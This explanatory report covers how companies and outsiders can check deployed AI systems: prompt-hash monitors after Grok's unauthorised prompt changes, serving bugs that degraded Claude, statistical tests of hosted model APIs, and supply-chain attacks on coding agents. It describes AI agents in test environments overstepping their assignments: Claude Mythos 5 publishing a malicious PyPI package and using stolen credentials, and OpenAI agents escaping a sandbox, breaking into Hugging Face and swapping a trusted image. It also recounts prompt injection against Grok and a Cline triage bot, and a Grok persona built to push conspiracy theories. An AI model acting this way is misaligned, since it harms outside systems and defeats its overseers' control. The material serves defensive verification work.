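The shoe retailer could treat its prompt as a signed artefact. It would put the prompt, the list of tools and the $100 refund limit in one release file, sign the file's hash after approval, and make its servers refuse anything unsigned. A separate monitor could then ask each server every minute for the hash of the configuration it is using (the hashes are invented):

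```
approved          $100 limit     3fa1...
running, 09:01    $100 limit     3fa1...    match
running, 09:02    $1000 limit    c7d8...    alert
```

A monitor like this would have raised an alarm at about 3:16 a.m. on 14 May if it kept the approved hash where the person changing the prompt could not edit it. A change that lasts 20 seconds could fall between two checks, so the server should also record the hash of the prompt in use with every answer. Investigators would then know which customers a change had affected.

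If the monitor hashes Grok's final prompt, the hash will differ legitimately from one user to the next. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files in xAI's repository as templates. Software turns a template into the final prompt by filling in details and leaving out some lines, such as the one about web search when search is off. In late 2024, Grok's prompt also began with the user's name, account name and location, according to Willison.

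The retailer can avoid this problem by running an imaginary customer with a fixed name and date through the live system and comparing the resulting prompt with an approved copy. In July, the old instructions came back through a code update, so a check of xAI's template files alone could have found no change. Comparing everything the live code sent to the model would have revealed the extra lines.

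None of this helps if the company treats every employee change as approved. In February, a monitor that compared the system prompt with the latest saved version would have found no difference.

### Requiring a second person's approval

xAI already had a review process in May, and someone got around it. One way this can happen is that reviewers approve changes in a repository while the servers read the prompt from a store that engineers can edit directly. xAI has not said whether the person used this route. The retailer can close it by having the servers check for two people's approvals of the exact hash before they load a prompt.

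To allow urgent fixes, one person could make a temporary change that alerts the rest of the team, even at 3 a.m., and expires after an hour unless a colleague approves it.

Requiring two approvals doesn't stop an intruder who controls two engineers' accounts. A manager can also order two employees to approve a biased instruction. That change is authorised, so the company's own comparison won't flag it, and outsiders may learn of it only if the company publishes the prompt or an employee speaks up.

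### Test questions and sudden changes of topic

The company can also send the chatbot a fixed set of questions after every change and check the answers. It should repeat the questions on a schedule too, because someone who bypasses the review will probably bypass any tests attached to it. By the same formula as for sampling parts of a quantised model, 29 questions give a 95% chance of catching a change that sends one reply in ten off topic. xAI has not published the share of replies that went off topic in May.

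The choice of questions matters more than their number when a change affects only one subject. Asking who spreads misinformation on X might have revealed the February instruction, but a thousand questions about baseball would not have. The July instructions made Grok echo hostile posts from earlier in the same thread, so testers would have needed whole conversations that contained such posts.

A monitor can also count how many real replies mention each topic. Suppose Grok writes 10,000 replies an hour, and five normally mention South Africa. A jump to 1,000 would be easy to notice, but news can also cause a rise. The US had resettled a group of white South Africans only days before the May incident, so more users than usual were probably asking about the country.

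A better measure would count only the replies that mention South Africa when the user has not. News coverage should raise this number only slightly, whereas the May change would have raised it sharply. This count would have missed the February change, because that change made Grok leave something out. Statistically comparing a model's outputs over time can detect some less obvious changes.

Output checks are also needed when the prompt hasn't changed. In August 2026, according to IBTimes UK, users wrote false accusations against Musk in their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them in public replies. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as data affects its behaviour as an instruction would. Comparing the running prompt with the approved one would not have detected it.

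### Whether outsiders can trust the published prompt

xAI disclosed more about its system prompts than most of its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025 and found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models.

For a while, outsiders could follow xAI's corrections in the repository. In mid-July 2025, the company found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, so it added a line telling the model to rely on independent analysis and published the change. But xAI updated the repository by hand. After the missing July instructions, Willison considered this clearly inadequate and recommended publishing every new prompt automatically when it goes into use. To reveal the July instructions, an automatic system would have had to publish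 the text that reached the model, since the template files might not have contained them.

xAI later updated its published prompts only rarely. A copy of its GitHub page from autumn 2025 shows the last update on 2 September. SourcePulse, which tracks open-source projects, later listed the repository as a year old and last changed six months earlier, and rated the project's responsiveness as "inactive". *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that outsiders have obtained, includes one for Grok 4.2, a newer model than any the Future of Life Institute found in the repository, so the published prompts were probably out of date.

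xAI released another set of prompts in July 2026, when it published the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, after users complained that the program had uploaded their files. Willison found the agent's main system prompt in the code. xAI had published everything in a single commit, so nobody could see how the prompt had changed over time. A user who builds the program from this code knows what it sends, but xAI's servers can still add text before the model reads it. The older repository includes prompts that xAI adds in this way for developers who use Grok in their own software.

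An outsider can ask Grok for its system prompt and compare the answer with the published one. If several separate conversations produce the same long text, the text is less likely to be made up, but it may still be incomplete or come from somewhere else. When a user extracted part of a prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, Willison could not rule out that the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. A model that searches the web could also repeat the published prompt, and the two would then match even if a different prompt was in use.

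Leaks can reveal that a published prompt is false or that one is missing, because they sometimes come from the live service. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website revealed the instructions for several of its characters, including one meant to convince users of conspiracy theories. The Future of Life Institute's list of what xAI had published contained no prompts for these characters. However, the absence of leaks doesn't show that the published version is complete.

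The AI Futures Project expects the law to deter companies from publishing false prompts, especially if it also protects employees who report them. That expectation is reasonable for deliberate deception, but a company can also publish the wrong prompt without knowing it, as xAI may have done before the July incident. The EU's AI Code of Practice asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Readers of the report would then have a reference copy, but they would need access to the live service to check whether the prompt in use matches it. An independent auditor with that access could run the same comparison as the retailer's monitor and publish the result without revealing any customer's conversations.

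## Faults introduced while serving a model: Anthropic in 2025 and tests of model APIs

A company can serve exactly the weights and prompt it approved and still give customers worse answers, because the software that runs the model also affects its output. In August and September 2025, three engineering mistakes degraded the answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, and user complaints led to its discovery. Outsiders can look for such faults by comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, but the most sensitive comparisons need the weights, which Anthropic does not publish.

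### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models, which include Sonnet, Opus and Haiku, on three kinds of chip: NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's API (the interface that programs use to send requests) or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in this system.

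| Fault | When it began | When Anthropic fixed it | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September, everywhere by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Answers contained nonsensical tokens | 25 August | 2 September | Not disclosed |
| A compiler bug removed likely tokens | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not disclosed |

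The routing fault sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and many more requests were misrouted. The worst hour was on 31 August. After one message went to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

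A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the nonsensical tokens. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison quotes Anthropic's first public notice, which dated the trouble with Opus 4.1 to the 56.5 hours before 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Sonnet 4 had the fault for several days longer.

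The compiler bug sometimes made the program running Claude discard the most probable token. Anthropic noticed this as early as December 2024 and added a workaround. Claude picks each token at random, favoring more probable ones. Its probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler converted some of the calculations to 32 bits for speed. In Anthropic's 16-bit format, 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to about 0.4004, but in 32 bits they remain different. Two steps of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, which sometimes caused the program to discard the top token.

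In late August 2025 engineers rewrote the code to correct the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. The company now uses an exact search, which is slightly less efficient.

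### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores the final answer can miss a stray token. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers had few bad examples to study.

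As with PoisonGPT, an average score can hide a small change. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower a 70% score by at most 0.56 points, and chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by more than twice that. A benchmark also can't detect misrouting unless its questions go through the live routing system. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which suggests it had not been doing so.

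Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, after they became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change. A single timeline of complaints and deployments would have made the connection easier to see.

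Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. It would catch Thai text in an English answer but not a wrong English word.

### Later investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026 Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API and the serving system were not at fault this time, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

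- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
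- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The lower reasoning setting and the word limit were approved changes that took effect as intended, so a comparison with the approved configuration would have found nothing wrong. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later asked it to review the faulty code along with related repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

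OpenAI investigated reports that its coding agent Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes several smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour rather than a single large cause. New features had encouraged some of these changes.

### Comparing an API's answers with a trusted copy

If the shoe retailer rents its model from a hosting company, it only sends prompts and receives text, so it can't hash the weights or inspect the routing. It can, however, compare the host's answers with answers from a copy it trusts. The comparison has to be statistical because models choose tokens at random, so individual answers can differ even when the models are identical.

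Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, a method for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The tester puts the same prompts to the API and the trusted copy many times, with the same settings, and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

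- P is the trusted copy, and p and p′ are two of its answers to the same prompt.
- Q is the API, and q and q′ are two of its answers to that prompt.
- k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.
- E means the average over all such pairs.

If the two sources behave identically, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. It rises when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

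Suppose the retailer asks three times what its shoes come in:

```
trusted copy     API
a blue box       one green bag
a blue box       one green bag
a red box        a green bag
```

The three pairs of answers from the trusted copy have 3, 2 and 2 matching words, an average of 7/3. The pairs from the API also average 7/3. Of the nine pairs that combine one answer from each source, three share the word "a" and six share nothing, an average of 1/3. The MMD is 7/3 + 7/3 − 2/3 = 4.

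To find out whether 4 is large, the retailer removes the labels, divides the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way, and computes the MMD each time:

```
original grouping       4.00
nine other groupings    0.67   0.11   0.11   -0.44   -0.44
                       -1.00  -1.00  -1.00   -1.00
```

The original grouping gives the highest value of the ten. If the two sources didn't differ, this would happen one time in ten, which is too often to justify an accusation. With five answers from each source, there would be 126 groupings, and the original would rank highest by chance less than 1% of the time. With hundreds of answers, there are too many groupings to list, so the tester shuffles the labels at random, perhaps a thousand times.

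To learn how large the MMD gets by chance, Gao and colleagues mostly compared the trusted copy with itself repeatedly. This requires more answers from the copy than shuffling labels does, but they found the same trends with both methods.

### What the two-sample test can detect

The power of a test is the share of real differences it detects. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). They set the test to flag an unchanged model about 5% of the time.

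The median hides large differences between models:

| Model | 4-bit version flagged | 8-bit version flagged | Unchanged model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit Gemma no more often than the unchanged one. It was also weak at telling 16-bit models from 32-bit ones. It always detected the substitution of an entirely different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family.

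Counting matches position by position can also miss differences between models. Suppose one model answers "red box" half the time and "blue bag" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "red bag" and "blue box". Each word is then as common at each position in one model as in the other, so the true MMD is zero even though the two models never give the same answer. Other ways of comparing text avoid this problem, but they need more samples to detect ordinary changes.

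In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity service they tested failed, and one was about as far from the genuine Llama-3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. A failure does not show why a service differed. A different chat template could cause one, so the researchers checked each prompt's length in tokens against the length the API reported.

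A pass isn't conclusive either, since all of Together AI's services passed even though the company had disclosed that it quantised models. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no company saw the results before publication.

However, the later paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, the rate at which it flags unchanged models. It also found large MMDs between copies of the same model, even when a reputable company served them. Differences in serving software can therefore cause false alarms as well as hide real changes.

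The retailer can use the two-sample test on a closed model, with the API's earlier answers as the reference. The test can then reveal changes over time, but not a fault that was there from the start. It would probably have missed Claude's routing fault in early August, when only about two of 250 answers would have come from the wrong servers.

### Moonshot's checks of companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can host them. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests how well the hosted versions call tools. The retailer's agent depends on tool calls because it has to look up an order before refunding it. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program sends each host a fixed set of prompts and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

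The program reports whether the two services call tools on the same prompts and whether the calls follow the required format. Moonshot measures the agreement with a score called F1. Suppose the official service calls a tool on 50 prompts, a host also calls one on 50, and 40 prompts are in both sets. F1 is 2 × 40 / (50 + 50), or 80%. If the host called tools on 50 other prompts instead, the totals would still match, but F1 would be zero.

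*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to the official service. These scores may be less bad than they seem, because even a developer's own services can disagree often. In November 2025, Moonshot listed its own faster "Turbo" service for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at 73% or more.

In the November table, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and its Turbo service made 1,984, a difference of 26. Fireworks, an outside host, made 1,703, or 255 fewer than the standard service. All 1,703 were in the right format, so checking only the format would have found no problem. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the table does not give the cause.

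The cause may lie outside the host's control. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used Moonshot's program to find out why Kimi K2 called tools poorly on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. vLLM's developers now recommend copies of the model with updated chat templates.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes other tests the company has since added. One uses competition mathematics problems that need long answers, because short tests can miss the effects of quantisation and of faults in the cache where a model stores its work on earlier text. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find problems before users do, and it plans a public leaderboard.

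Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it competes with the companies it grades. Others can rerun the tool-calling test to check Moonshot's results, but a dishonest host could recognise the fixed prompts and send them to a better model.

### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

Someone who has the model's weights can check a host much more closely with Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues that checks each token separately. Rerunning a prompt and comparing the two full answers is not enough, because small rounding differences can change one token, after which the texts diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the most probable token.

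A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. vLLM and most other modern serving programs add a random number to each score and output the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a host and a verifier who use the same seed get the same numbers. Here is an invented example:

| Next token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
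| return | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| replace | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The verifier expects "return". If the host produced "return", the token gets a divergence of zero. If it produced "refund", the divergence is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and for "replace" it is 1.7. In general:

δ = (ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T·g(c))

- v is the token the verifier expects, and c is the one the host produced.
- ℓ is a token's score, and g is its random number.
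- T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the random numbers matter (1 in the example).

Suppose the host's GPU rounds differently and lowers the score of "return" by 0.01. "Return" still has the highest total, so the token doesn't change. Rounding can change the token only when two totals are almost tied, and then δ is tiny. A different model or a faulty sampling program can produce a much larger δ. The verifier caps extreme values of δ and averages over many tokens.

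The verifier gives the model the host's whole answer and computes the scores for all positions at once, which is usually several times faster than generating the answer again. It scores each position from the host's own preceding text, so one different token does not affect the comparison of the tokens after it.

### Error rates of the token comparison

The researchers tested the method on three open models, using about a million tokens for most setups. One altered model matched the expected token 92–93% of the time even though its weights were stored in only 4 bits each, so a single short answer may contain no evidence of the change. The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is an AUROC (here, the chance that an altered batch diverges more than an honest one), so 50% is no better than guessing.

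| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit cache | 83.2% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

These figures cover every possible alarm threshold. With at most 1% false alarms allowed, the 4-bit weights took about 1,000 tokens to detect reliably, and the temperature change remained undetectable even with 10,000. Honest runs on different GPUs varied enough to hide it. When the host and verifier used the same kind of GPU and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change.

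Running Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM is an honest setup, but it produced divergences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. The researchers left these runs out of their main results and reported them separately. This makes the main results look better, though a verifier could reasonably decide that so large a difference is unacceptable. Someone has to decide which differences count as harmless before the test can produce a result.

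The researchers also simulated a fault in which the program picked at random between the two most likely tokens, regardless of their scores, 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, average divergence did not reveal the fault, but counting only the most extreme divergences revealed it with 10,000 tokens. This suggests a verifier should check both measures, since Claude's compiler bug also affected tokens only occasionally.

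A company could use the method on its own servers, but the trusted copy must not share the fault, because two TPU servers with the same compiler bug could produce matching results. In Anthropic's case, the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a reference copy running on those could have revealed the discrepancy.

Cross-entropy, a simpler measure, is the average surprise of the host's tokens under the trusted model. It needs no shared seed, but it takes about five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes. A dishonest host can also defeat it by serving a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, which brings the average back to normal. Token-DiFR detected the change even then.

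If the host cooperates further, it can send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. The researchers detected 4-bit weights from two tokens this way. However, the record doesn't show that the model chose the text, because a dishonest host could write any text and then run the correct model over it to produce a valid record.

### A test of five hosts, and what each method needs

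Most hosts do not let customers set the seed in a known way, but a customer can avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each.

Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model it advertised, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence, so these results do not show that either served a worse model.

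A dishonest host could also serve the right model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the customer needs the seed and the host's sampling code.

| Method | What the tester needs | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Answers from a trusted copy, or earlier answers from the same API | By anyone, for changes over time |
| Moonshot's tool-calling test | The developer's results for the same prompts | By anyone, if the developer publishes them |
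| Token comparison | The weights, the sampling code and the seed (or a temperature of zero) | Only by someone with the weights |
| Record of internal activity | The weights and a record from the host | Only by someone with the weights |

The researchers did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Many hosts use it for speed, and a verifier would need to know which tokens the large model had replaced.

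### Why changes on rare inputs pass

All these methods average over many answers, so they work best on changes that affect most answers. By the formula for sampling parts of a quantised model, a tester needs 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, the initial rate of Claude's routing fault. At the rate on Google's service, the tester would need at least 749,000. Even if the tester encountered the fault, one bad answer among thousands might not change the average enough to raise an alarm.

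The requests also have to be independent. Claude's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so 373 messages in one conversation might all have gone to a server without the fault. A tester should start new conversations, preferably from several accounts.

A deliberate change can be harder to find than an accident because the attacker can choose which inputs it affects, as with the planted triggers described earlier. Checking a random sample of real conversations helps because some may contain the trigger, but the verifier can detect the change only if the sample includes one of them.

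### Checking the server instead of its answers

A customer can also ask for evidence about the server that runs the model. In hardware attestation, a chip in the server hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot extract. The customer's device compares the hash with an approved one before sending any data.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, works this way. It handles requests from iPhones and other Apple devices that are too demanding for the device itself:

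1. Apple publishes the software its servers may run and records its hashes in a transparency log.
2. Each server produces signed evidence of the software it started.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hashes in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.

If an employee or intruder started a server with altered software, the software's hash would not be in the log, so devices would not send the server requests it could read. This protects every request, including rare ones, and needs no trusted copy of the model. But users have to trust Apple's chips and the key inside them, and the log is useful only if somebody examines the published software.

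Attestation also cannot show that approved software works correctly. The compiler bug that affected Claude was in code that Anthropic had deployed on purpose, so a server running that code would have passed attestation. A server that received a misrouted request could have passed too, because it was a genuine Anthropic server with the wrong configuration for that request. A customer would have noticed the misrouting only if the attestation evidence included the server's configuration and the device checking it had the correct configuration for comparison.

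A mathematical proof of each calculation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but generating one is currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove the calculation of a single token from a seven-billion-parameter model. Such a proof would show only that the host followed the specified calculation, so it would not reveal a mistake in the specification either.

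## Coding agents as targets and as sources of tampering

A coding agent can read a project's files, edit them and run commands, usually with the permissions of the developer who started it. Someone who alters the agent's release can use those permissions on every machine that installs it. An agent can also do the tampering itself. During tests in 2026, agents published a malicious package, replaced a trusted file in a company's package store and tricked a simulated reviewer into accepting harmful code, none of which was part of their assignments.

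### Amazon Q Developer: harmful instructions in plain English

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant installed as an extension to VS Code, a code editor. In July 2025 an attacker added code to version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the project's build configuration had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to commit code to the public repository, and the next release automatically included the commit.

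The added code ran when a user opened the extension. It was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent, but a syntax error made the call fail, according to the vulnerability record that the security company Tenable reproduces. Nudge Security says the injected commands could have threatened files and cloud resources.

An attacker who can call an agent doesn't have to write the destructive code:

```
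ordinary malware      code that finds the user's files and deletes them
instructed agent      code that starts the agent, plus a sentence telling it to delete them
```

A malware scanner can recognise the deletion code in the first case. In the second, it finds a call to a legitimate program and some English text, both of which are normal in a coding assistant. A language model that reads the differences between versions, like Elastic's, is more likely to notice the request in that text. But the attacker could word the request more innocently, for instance as freeing up disk space.

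Version 1.84.0 would have passed the usual release checks because it came from the real repository through the real release process. A rule requiring a second person to approve every commit in a release would have stopped it, as long as the token could not override the rule.

In the first version of the bulletin, AWS credited outside security researchers with reporting the change, described it as an "attempted" modification, and said it had not affected users. Two days later AWS revised the bulletin to say that the extension had shipped with the malicious code. Someone who read only the first version would have had little reason to search their machines for the malicious code.

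To help with that search, AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0. A company can look for files with this hash, and a match means it has a copy of the tampered version. This method finds only exact copies, so it misses the modified copies of the extension that AWS also told users to update.

### Cline: a release that installed a second agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the only change besides the version number was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. Cline's main program had the same hash as in the previous version.

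OpenClaw is legitimate software, so a scanner looking for known malware would have found none. But the people who installed Cline had not asked for a second agent. The script also requested the latest version of OpenClaw, so the code it installed depended on the day, and a scan of the Cline package could not have covered it.

The release still differed from its predecessors in ways a program could check. StepSecurity found that someone had published it manually from a human account, with no provenance, whereas legitimate releases came from an automated pipeline and had attestations. Endor Labs researcher Plate (2026) concluded from the package's metadata that the attacker had bypassed Cline's trusted publishing. Rizwan, however, mentions attestations only from version 2.4.0 onwards. The accounts are consistent if Cline had already adopted trusted publishing but an old token still worked,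 as happened at Ultralytics.

Cline released a clean version and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated after 7 hours and 57 minutes. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release about 14 minutes after publication, but also states in the same sentence that it was live for eight hours before anyone flagged it. If 14 minutes is right, nearly all the exposure came after detection, as with LiteLLM in October. The figure of 4,000 machines is also uncertain, because Cline's post-mortem gives no count.

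### How an outsider could reach Cline's publishing token

In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted bug reports and requests submitted on GitHub. Anyone could submit one, and Claude could run commands on the build machine while processing it. An attacker could therefore put instructions in the title of a report and get Claude to carry them out.

The workflow had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a build cache with the nightly release workflow. An attacker could therefore poison the cache and steal the publishing tokens when the next release ran. According to *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Khan, the flaw was open from 21 December to 9 February. Khan reported it privately on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February.

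Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Eight days later, someone used the exposed token. Cline now tests whether old credentials have stopped working, which would have revealed the mistake.

The attacker probably got the token through the bug-sorting workflow. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states this as fact. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test of the flaw before Khan published it and used it to steal the project's secrets. Rizwan says only that a third party used the exposed token, but he credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. That supports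 the other two accounts, although Cline has not published logs of the theft.

Afterwards Cline audited every release made while the flaw was open. It compared the npm packages with the source code file by file. For the editor extensions, Rizwan describes a weaker check that matched each version to a tag and an authorised workflow run. The malicious TanStack packages also came from an authorised run, so this check could miss an extension altered through a poisoned cache. There is no evidence that anyone altered one.

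### When malware edits an agent's settings

The worm that spread through TanStack's packages in May 2026 also changed the settings of coding agents such as Claude Code. When they start, many of these tools read a settings file that can list commands to run automatically. Malware that adds a command there will run again the next time the developer opens the agent, even if they have deleted the infected package. If the file is in a shared repository, colleagues may receive the command too.

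A project's configuration files can be dangerous even if none of its packages are infected. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q that let commands in these files run automatically when someone opened the project. The user first had to confirm that they trusted the project, but developers routinely do so for downloaded code they have not yet read.

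The shoe retailer should review these files as it reviews code. A monitor can compare each developer's settings with the approved version, as in this invented example:

```
                      approved           found on a laptop
agent may             read, edit         read, edit, run any command
run at start          (nothing)          setup.js
```

The monitor has to check each developer's home folder as well as the repository, because many agents read settings from both. It should also cover files of written instructions, because a sentence telling the agent to skip a failing security test can do as much harm as a new command. Only someone who reads that sentence as an instruction will notice the problem.

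### Claude Mythos 5 publishes a package

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. The model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products. Its prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on. The prompt set no limits on where the model could search.

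Mythos 5 found setup instructions for the fictional company's developers that included installing a Python package that did not exist. It opened an account on PyPI and published a malicious package under that name. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it.

One of the 15 belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. The package stole credentials from the company's scanner, and the model used them to get into other systems at the company. Elastic's tool avoids this danger because it reads packages without running them.

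PyPI's systems stopped the package, but nobody at Anthropic or at Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, noticed the attack at the time. Anthropic found it in July 2026 while reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

Anthropic first reported that the model had believed it was in a simulation, but later wrote that it should not have made such a strong claim from the model's written reasoning alone. Its researchers had restarted the model from points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators therefore can't rely on an agent's written reasoning to explain a release, just as they can't rely on a commit message.

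### Agents tamper with OpenAI's package store

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review began in OpenAI's research environment. Agents taking cybersecurity tests there had no direct internet access, so they got software from Artifactory, an internal package store. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI reports that the agents exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face.

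The agents also tampered with the store. From 9 July, an agent tried to run its own container image on a machine it had been assigned to attack. It exploited a flaw that made the store save the agent's image under the name of a trusted one. A system that later requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

A system that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the substitute. Routinely checking the store's images against their publishers' hashes could have exposed the substitute even if no system had requested it.

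OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent searching the network, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but decided not to stop it. On 5 July, after the store failed, responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

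The alerts worked, but an attack is hard to recognise during a test that is supposed to produce attacks. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

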